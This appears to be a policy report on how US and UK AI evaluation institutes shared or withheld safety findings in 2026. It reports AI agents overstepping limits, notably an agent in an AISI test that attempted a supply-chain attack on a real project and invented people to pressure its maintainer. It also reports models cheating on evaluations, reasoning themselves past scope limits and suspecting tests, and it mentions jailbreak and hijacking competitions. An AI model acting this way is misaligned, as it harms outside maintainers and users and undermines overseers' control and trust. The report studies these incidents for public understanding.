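The attacks themselves were much harder to get. Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on models that anyone can download. AISI and CAISI received the full data. The public received the test software and 95 attacks on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. None of those 95 attacks had worked on a closed model.

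This arrangement keeps dangerous material from attackers, but it also withholds some of the most useful attacks from other developers. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, including OpenAI's. Between 44% and 81% of the attacks worked, depending on the model. OpenAI was due to receive only those that someone had also used successfully on its own models. No attack that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus 4.5, so the attacks that anyone could download were probably the least useful to a developer with strong defences.

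Seeing an attack helps a developer fix an agent more than knowing whose model it worked against. AISI and CAISI could have shown OpenAI an attack from the Claude data without naming Claude. CAISI said it would use the data to advise on future competitions and improve its own tests, but it did not mention passing attacks to other developers.

The competition itself reached at least one more company, the newer developer Reflection. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Gray Swan held the competition several more times up to August 2026. Reflection also entered its Beam model in a related public contest with cash prizes for successful hijacks, and helped pay for that contest with other developers.

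## Classified testing and the end of public reports in the United States, June to November 2026

In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. About a week earlier President Trump had signed an order that made classified tests part of American AI policy. Classification alone does not explain the halt in publication, because some of what officials withheld that year contained no dangerous knowledge, and the order allowed agencies to share results with developers.

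### What Trump ordered

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) is mostly about cybersecurity. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests of how well AI models perform cyber operations, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the tests measure only cyber capabilities, a model that was good at designing pathogens but bad at hacking would fall outside the order.

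The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, has the main role. Its director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, and several other officials. The order's wording is unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models reach it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director also decides on each model. That seems the better reading, since the order names nobody else to do so.

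The order does not mention CAISI. The closest it comes to giving CAISI a formal role is requiring the agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government. Trump did not revoke that designation, but developers now had a second place to take their unreleased models, backed by more powerful officials.

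Participation is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence. A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to these partners, so the public might wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

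One provision directs the agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so Trump expected some results of the secret tests to leave the government. Another makes the government's access to models subject to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. An NSA official who wanted to warn Google about a weakness in OpenAI's model could cite the first provision, but OpenAI could object by citing the second.

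The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers who join may face more probing questions about their models' design, their training data and the results of their own attack tests. The answers could help testers work out why a safeguard failed, which is hard to do from outside. The paper also notes that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmarks. CAISI had staff who could do that work, but nobody was required to ask them.

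### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Trump also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. Its staff are supposed to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, verify reported ones, decide which matter most and help distribute patches. The clearinghouse looks more like a system for sharing lessons than anything else in the order, because it is meant to collect flaws from some organisations and get fixes to others.

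A software vulnerability is a mistake in code, and it usually has a specific fix that everyone who uses the code can install. The two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 were software vulnerabilities. A flaw in a program that several developers use to confine their test agents would suit the clearinghouse even better, because one patch would protect them all.

If an agent breaks out of a test because it pursues its task too single-mindedly, however, the cause is probably in its training, and a second developer can't install a patch for that. If a filter misses requests split over several messages, a patch for it won't help a second developer either, unless both use the same filter. Read literally, the order lets the clearinghouse share lessons about the software around a model, but hardly any about the model itself.

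Its staff may interpret their job more broadly, but outsiders can't tell. In September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for records about GOLD EAGLE and the testing framework. The group's *Complaint* (2026) argues that independent evaluators have no way to know whether the clearinghouse accepts reports of incidents like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Companies also need legal protection before they will share much. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) explains that GOLD EAGLE appears to depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about cyber threats. The act was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it, and a senior official admitted that without it "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The act does not specifically mention AI,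 so a cautious company lawyer might approve a report about a flaw in code but advise against one about a model that deceived its testers.

### How a finding gets out of a classified test

To read classified information, a person must have both a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check, and a need to know, meaning that their work requires that particular information. An engineer at Anthropic with clearance for tests on nuclear questions would have no right to see the cyber benchmark. Anyone given access signs an agreement not to share the information with people who lack access.

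NSA testers might get developer A's model to break into a copy of a power company's network by splitting up their requests so that the filter misses them. The network's design, the software flaw that the model exploited and the model's score would probably all be classified, but the weakness in the filter need not be. In general the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so if developer A discovers the weakness for itself, it can tell anyone.

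A's position is harder if it first hears of the weakness from the testers. A cleared employee who attends a classified briefing can't paraphrase it for uncleared colleagues, because a paraphrase of classified information is still classified. The employee may tell them only what officials have approved, perhaps an instruction to make the filter read whole conversations. Engineers could follow that instruction, but they would have trouble checking whether the repair worked without the examples that got past the filter.

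Officials could reach developer B by briefing a cleared employee there, who would face the same restrictions, or by preparing an unclassified version of the finding. Agencies normally mark each paragraph of a classified document with its level of secrecy, which makes it easier to extract the parts that can be shared. They can also write a summary that omits the secret parts, or an official with the authority can declassify the whole finding. These steps all take time and need approval, but they are familiar. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on access to models, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The nuclear-weapons agency did something similar when it wrote a list of warning signs for Anthropic, although only after a year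 of testing.

Hickok expects participating companies to learn how their own models score. But she warns that even the people who built a model, and who would have to repair it, may not be told its results if they lack clearance.

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, is unlikely to fill the gap. Agencies can refuse under several exemptions, and four of them matter here:

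- **Exemption 1** covers classified national-security information.
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another law protects from disclosure.
- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.
- **Exemption 5** covers internal deliberations and legal advice.

An agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the protected parts. For the split-request flaw, Exemption 1 would protect the test, Exemption 4 might protect the design of A's filter, and Exemption 5 might protect a draft warning to B. If A had reported the flaw through the clearinghouse, Exemption 3 could also apply, because the 2015 act also shields what companies share from public records requests. This protection encourages companies to tell the government about flaws, but it makes it harder for anyone else to learn of them.

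### From a deleted announcement to a halt

Before Trump signed the order, White House officials had begun to control what CAISI published. In May they told it to remove its announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the order, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department did not explain the removal.

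Copies of NIST's text stayed online at a press-release service, so the deletion did not keep the agreements secret. The text names the companies, outlines the testing and quotes CAISI's director, Chris Fall, on the need for "independent, rigorous measurement science". It has no test results and describes no attack, so officials can't have deleted it to hide a dangerous finding. They may have disliked its timing or the prominence it gave CAISI.

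In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented Trump's order, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by the Journal. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, did not deny this in the statement the Journal quoted, saying only that the administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Five months later, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) confirmed that the center had stopped publishing. The halt is therefore well supported, but the account of who ordered it and why is less so.

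The extent of the halt is less clear. The Journal's sources spoke of model assessments, while the Associated Press wrote more broadly that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. If the halt covered only assessments like those of DeepSeek and Kimi, American developers lost fairly little, but they lost much more if it also covered posts like those on hijacked agents and on cheating in tests. CAISI also made public some results for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that June, so the halt was either incomplete or not immediate.

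Officials had presented the halt as temporary. The order's last deadlines passed on 1 August, but the Associated Press reported that CAISI had still not resumed public reports as of 8 November. It also reported that Congress began asking in August why they had stopped.

### A framework that only companies saw

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed the agencies had finished their framework for testing models on time, but did not describe its contents. According to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, the White House held a meeting about the framework on 4 August that reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Some of these companies had seen no details before that day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* adds that the framework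 was expected to resemble evaluations already under way, so the tests may not have changed much.

Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from people briefed on White House meetings, who spoke to Axios and whose accounts Protect Democracy summarised for the court. According to these accounts, the framework applies to closed models, which users can't download, with advanced capabilities that could put national security at risk. This is vaguer than the cyber threshold in the order. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who used it, and the company's own employees would have restricted access.

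If that last detail is right, it could slow repairs. Engineers who heard of a new way past a safeguard would want to try it on the model at once, but they might have to wait until the review ended. Other developers would be even worse off, because they might not know the model had been reviewed at all. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or even say who took part.

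Politicians and advocacy groups called for publication. The five senators warned on 3 August that a "black-box" process for restricting models could drive customers to Chinese ones, although their letter was about access to models, not CAISI's reports. In September the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to the White House asking for the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups also wanted it published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Democrats pressed the White House again in early October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

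On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis, but not for the secret benchmarks or the threshold. It sued on 1 September, after none of the agencies had produced anything, and narrowed its request further in mid-September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month.

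The government's answer, dated 30 October, was that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter and its index, which lists 30 records with 60 pages between them:

| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
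| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The first entry is hard to reconcile with what officials had said earlier. Exemption 1 applies only to classified information, but in August a White House official had told Axios that the framework was unclassified and that the White House still would not "broadcast" it. Either that official was mistaken, part of the document is classified, or someone classified it later. Officials had also discussed it with at least six companies, whose staff would have needed clearance to see any classified parts.

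Even without their contents, the messages about trusted partners show that officials were approving early access to models before they had finished the rules for it. The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was complete. Officials withheld the partners' names partly because the names came from the companies' confidential customer lists, an ordinary commercial reason that would apply even if nothing had been classified.

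The index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, so a developer outside the programme couldn't learn from it what kinds of failure the clearinghouse accepts or what a company must promise in return.

### Three directors, a new name and the White House

Few people at CAISI had the standing to resist the halt. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center, and the White House had him removed after four days. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned about three months later. The department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, an engineer who already ran NIST, became acting director, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

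On 12 October the White House was planning to bring in three senior officials from CAISI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. This may be a looser version of the October plan.

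That autumn the center also became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name probably had little to do with its work. In September Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and the Pentagon renamed its own AI office in November. Guidance for the Marine Corps gave the new term the old term's legal meaning, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The center's 2025 renaming came with a new list of duties, but nobody announced one this time.

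Trump's Super Intelligence Force is likely to matter more. It coordinates AI policy across the government under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its members include the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes its task as reconciling "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet. An intelligence chief is used to handling secrets and deciding who needs to know them. Clayton could order agencies to write up test results for developers, but he has less reason than a standards agency to publish them.

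### The arguments over secrecy

Supporters of secrecy have a good case for keeping the test questions secret. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which cyber-attacks the government can detect. A published threshold might also tempt a developer to aim for a score just below it. UK AISI has kept its test methods confidential since 2024 for a similar reason, but has not classified all of them.

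Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends more of the secrecy, though its columnist concedes that nobody would trust a secret process for approving medicines or testing cars. He thinks private companies know more about AI safety than the government does, and that the review is mainly useful for giving officials an early look at new models. Officials could use this early access to prepare cyber defences or attacks, which they would want to keep private. If he is right, the government never meant the review to produce lessons for developers, and it would not be surprising if it produced few.

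Critics mostly accept that the tests should be secret but object to hiding the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials could protect sensitive details with targeted restrictions while publishing the criteria and the definition of a covered model. Otherwise, nobody can check whether the evaluators are competent or whether a company got approval through its political connections. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, makes the worry about political connections more concrete by citing the administration's record of retaliating against AI companies. That record could also hinder the sharing of safety lessons, because a developer that expects punishment will be slower to report a failure.

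The Associated Press reported similar objections to the changes at CAISI. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, saw the appointments of Clayton and Michael as part of an effort to treat model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy. He feared that this effort would draw attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and he wanted officials to explain their decisions in public. Others told the AP that closer ties to Trump might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

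Protect Democracy's argument applies most directly to developers. Within about six weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and two independent research groups had published long accounts of it. Companies and evaluators began working on defences, but they could not know whether the government's tests covered the same failure, or whether their repairs would conflict with secret federal requirements. The government could address this by publishing a list of the kinds of failure it tests for, without revealing any test questions. Attackers would gain almost nothing from such a list.

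### What CAISI went on doing

CAISI continued to test models after it stopped publishing. The Journal reported this in June and Transformer in July, and in October CNA described the center as having a role in the new framework. Its staff still included Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review before release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News. His comment suggests that private feedback to the developer, the second of the four steps, continued after publication stopped, though he did not say whether the testers had found flaws.

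NIST's other public work also continued. In July it launched a public evaluation platform. NIST's renamed AI consortium had about 280 members, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists a task group on chemical and biological security. Competing developers could in principle compare failures there, but NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements since 2024, so it is hard to know whether they did. Such work can improve everyone's tests, but it does not tell one developer what CAISI found in another's model.

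### Why the reports stopped

A lack of money is the weakest explanation for the end of public reports. Experts cited in the Journal's article considered CAISI underfunded, but CAISI was also small in 2025, when it published several long reports. A shortage would more likely have reduced its output gradually, but officials told it to stop. Money may still matter later, because a small staff doing classified work will have little time to write public versions.

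The administration's quarrel with Anthropic explains the change in CAISI's leadership better than it explains the halt in assessments. Some officials believed the quarrel was the reason for Burns's removal, and Transformer partly attributes the decision to it. But the halt applied to every developer's models, and the announcement that officials deleted in May was about three of Anthropic's competitors. The quarrel may have contributed to the halt indirectly, by leading officials to replace Burns, a respected researcher, with a director who left after three months.

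Pressure from developers seems even less likely. In the week of Trump's order, OpenAI published a policy paper calling for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the center's testing and its relationships with companies. OpenAI had its own interests here, since analysts told the Journal that companies might worry about security officials slowing their releases, but it probably wouldn't have campaigned for a stronger CAISI if it wanted the center silenced.

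Security doctrine could explain the timing of the halt. Officials tied it to an order about classified tests, when the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed them. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI could share its findings because it was a civilian agency, and that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. But concern about dangerous details better justifies editing or delaying a report than stopping all of them, and CAISI had published reports on Chinese models without including instructions for attackers.

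Rivalry between agencies better explains why the halt was so broad. According to the Journal, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security a bigger role in evaluating models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and they saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross wanted more say. Transformer's account of June also supports this explanation. CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's new models days before the Commerce Department restricted it, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. In October the White House was planning to put CAISI's senior staff under Cairncross and Kratsios, and an official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

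The Journal's account calls for some caution because its unnamed sources may have had a stake in the dispute. Lutnick had also invited Cairncross to help run the center, so Cairncross was not simply taking it over against Lutnick's wishes. The two explanations are compatible, because security concerns gave Cairncross a reason to intervene and the contest for control may have led him to stop more than security required.

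If security had been the only reason CAISI stopped publishing reports, it should have been able to publish edited versions once the framework was in place in August. It apparently had not done so by November. This favours the struggle for control as an explanation, but CAISI had only an acting director and may also have had nobody willing to ask for permission to resume publishing.

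## The British institute's publications in 2026 and the comparison with the United States

AISI has had a security mandate since February 2025 and works closely with Britain's cyber and intelligence agencies, yet it published more evaluations of named models in 2026 than in the two previous years together. A security mandate alone is therefore a poor explanation for the American halt, although the two institutes also differ in money, staff and politics, each of which could explain part of the gap.

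### A security institute that kept publishing

Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. He was presumably Adam Beaumont, whom AISI's blog named as director that December. AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* under him. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report would become a regular publication, but AISI's blog had announced no second edition by late November 2026.

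UK AISI's blog index lists about 40 posts from February to the end of October 2026. Nineteen date from June or later, after White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments. Many posts announce partnerships or free software and contain no findings. The blog also covers subjects outside the ministers' 2025 list, such as chatbots that flatter their users and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

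Several of AISI's posts contain findings that other developers could use. In February it described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July it published early findings from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, and reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The monitor work involved more than one company, so it is the kind of general finding the UK government had in mind when it proposed AISI as an intermediary.

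Britain differs most from the United States in what it publishes about cyber-attacks. American officials made their cyber tests secret, while AISI published its hardest one on 1 December with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would take control of the network.

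AISI acknowledged three weaknesses in the test: it had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The NCSC published its own advice alongside the result, telling organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. The evaluation is more useful to network defenders than to other developers because it measures an ability and doesn't expose a failed safeguard. But the NCSC helped review the network and then commented publicly on the outcome, which makes it hard to argue that a security agency's involvement must keep such results secret.

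### What AISI withholds

AISI's 2024 policy was to keep its methods confidential and publish a selection of its results. Its blog now describes its approach in friendlier terms, saying that it shares "many of our tools, findings, and organisational updates so everyone can benefit". The word "many" still lets AISI choose what to withhold. In August 2026 it went a little further, saying that it exists to find problems and share what it learns so that others can address them before more capable systems come into use, including inside AI companies. This is close to a promise to share lessons, but it gives other developers no right to be told what AISI has learned.

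Biology is still the most obvious gap. The two posts on chemistry and biology in the 2026 index cover specialist protein models and coding agents that try to rebuild biological software. Neither measures how much a named chatbot would help someone make a weapon. AISI had begun withholding results of that kind before it became a security institute.

### The incident in AISI's own tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a failure by the institute during a July 2026 exercise that compared an old cyber range (a simulated network for a model to break into) with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. It gave the models access to the open internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

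On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code slipped into a software project spreads to everyone who uses the software. The agent had targeted a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gives 4 August as the date AISI made the incident public.

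AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs, but an average of about nine runs each is too few to show that those models were safe.

Even the comparison of runs is shaky, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol's single bad run was probably also affected by another agent. OpenAI (2026) explains that its model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and also put a server holding attack code for the test network on the open internet,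 where it did not work. Without that token, GPT-5.6 Sol might have done less.

AISI took some of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task without going beyond its limits. Nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and nobody was watching the runs live. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the mistakes don't explain all of the misbehaviour. AISI also could not tell to what extent the agents believed that the people they deceived were part of the exercise.

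### Three OpenAI models in simulation

AISI then built a test to measure how common the behaviour was. In September it reported on GPT-6 Astra, and news outlets covered the report as a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. The study also included GPT-5.5. All three are OpenAI models, so the study compares one developer's successive products rather than those of rivals.

For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios. In each one, the tested model attempts a difficult hacking challenge with a list of permitted targets. It usually starts from a summary of earlier attempts, all of which failed, and finds that it seems to have internet access. A second model, mostly Anthropic's Opus 5, simulates the computer systems' replies, so nothing reaches the real internet. The researchers ran each scenario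 five times with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off and recorded how far the model went, from looking up an outside software project to delivering malicious code to it.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested in fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to open a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

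Souly and colleagues looked more closely at the 10 scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to attack. It completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 after they added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs on these scenarios, whereas the two older models never asked. It always got the same automatic reply, to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

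The main weakness of the study is that GPT-6 Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. A model that thinks no real people will be harmed may act more recklessly than it would on the real internet. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the increase, but they point out that GPT-6 Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real. The model also claimed to have spotted errors that weren't there. In one case it dismissed a file's fingerprint as fake for having 63 characters, when it actually had 64. Attacking an outside project also broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not the project existed.

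OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, had given a very different picture. It described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. It cited, among other tests, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both results could be right, since AISI used unusually hard tasks with an obvious temptation, while OpenAI's simulation drew on its staff's coding work. A developer deciding how to test its next model would want to know about both results, and AISI's separate report made that possible.

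### Eight models from two rivals

The true comparison between rival companies came on 23 October, when AISI announced a follow-up on the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

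| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
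| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mostly because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same attitude might well attack. Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem, since it stated in 89% of runs that the results it saw were fabricated.

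Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident. They stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, edited the summary of its work so far, and let it continue in a simulation. The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 usually answered, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task without being asked about an attack, it attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

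They call this "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and often concluded that the maintainer was an AI too, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Its bad arguments always favoured the conclusion that let it carry on. Other models also argued badly, but less often. The researchers suspect that training rewards finishing a task too strongly, but they admit that their evidence is indirect because they lack details of how the companies train their models.

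Much of this evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect the causes of their behavior. The scenarios are also all hacking challenges, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would misbehave on other tasks, such as booking a flight.

### What a third developer could use

Google DeepMind had no model in the October study, but it builds agents and has to test their hacking skills. It could adopt three changes from AISI's incident report: granting internet access only when a test needs it, watching runs as they happen, and checking that the task has a permitted solution. A team could make these changes without knowing how Anthropic or OpenAI trains its models.

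The September study adds two simple precautions for anyone who runs agents. They can state explicitly that anything not listed is out of scope, and they can replace an automatic "proceed" message with one that a model can't mistake for approval. GPT-6 Astra still attacked in 4 of 49 runs after the first change, and Souly and colleagues did not test the second. The study also prints the opening instructions and summaries for five scenarios. The simulation tool, Petri, has a public version, so Google could build a similar test for its next model, though AISI used an improved internal version.

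Google would learn much less about stopping the behaviour. AISI can't explain what in Anthropic's training produced it, and if Anthropic knows why its later models did better, the public did not learn it from AISI. AISI still shared more than it did in May 2024, when it identified the models only by colour and described their weaknesses in a few lines. It now names the failing models, quotes their reasoning and suggests a cause.

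AISI agreed with Anthropic that a small number of researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group got versions without the sensitive details. Anthropic had said it planned to assess the transcripts itself, and it has since published that assessment. AISI was also sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, for an independent review. The arrangement resembles how agencies prepare a less secret version of a classified finding, and AISI put it in place within three months without any law on classification. A similar agreement could cover a second developer, but AISI did not announce one.

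### Who gets credit in the system cards

Competitors can also learn about an institute's findings from developers' system cards. Transformer reports that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

The part of this claim about Britain fits the June complaint in the House of Lords about the flaws AISI had found in Mythos and Fable 5. Souly and colleagues also mention that the GPT-6 Astra card used results from an earlier version of their test.

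The American half of the comparison rests on Transformer's reading of the cards and is harder to interpret. A missing credit doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing. Many of the models it received had reduced safeguards, so it had less chance to find flaws in the finished safeguards. Its findings might also be classified, or it might have asked the companies not to mention them. CAISI probably didn't lack the skill, because OpenAI credited it in September 2025 with discovering the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI had already lost "safety" from its name by then, so if the credits did stop, the cause is probably something that happened to it over the following year.

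### A count of published evaluations

The next table lists, by half-year, the reports each institute published mainly to measure particular models. It leaves out studies of test methods, such as CAISI's work on hijacking and both institutes' posts on cheating. It also leaves out AISI's incident report and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pooled results without naming the models that failed.

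| Half-year | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 1: five unnamed models | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 2: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both with CAISI | 2: the same joint reports |
| January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| July–December 2025 | 1: three Claude models, tested for misalignment | 2: DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking |
| January–June 2026 | 3: seven models on cyber ranges, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | 1: DeepSeek V4 Pro |
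| July–December 2026 | 5: open models on cyber tasks, Kimi K3 (with CAISI), GPT-6 Astra, eight models after the incident, Zero Energy | 2: Kimi K3 (with AISI), GLM-5.2 |

These are minimum counts. The British column relies mainly on AISI's blog, which may omit research papers, and the American one may miss a minor report. The results for GLM-5.2 could also be counted under June, when its developer released the model. A stricter reader might exclude two of AISI's last five, because they resulted from an incident that AISI could hardly have kept secret once GitHub users had seen the agent's fake accounts.

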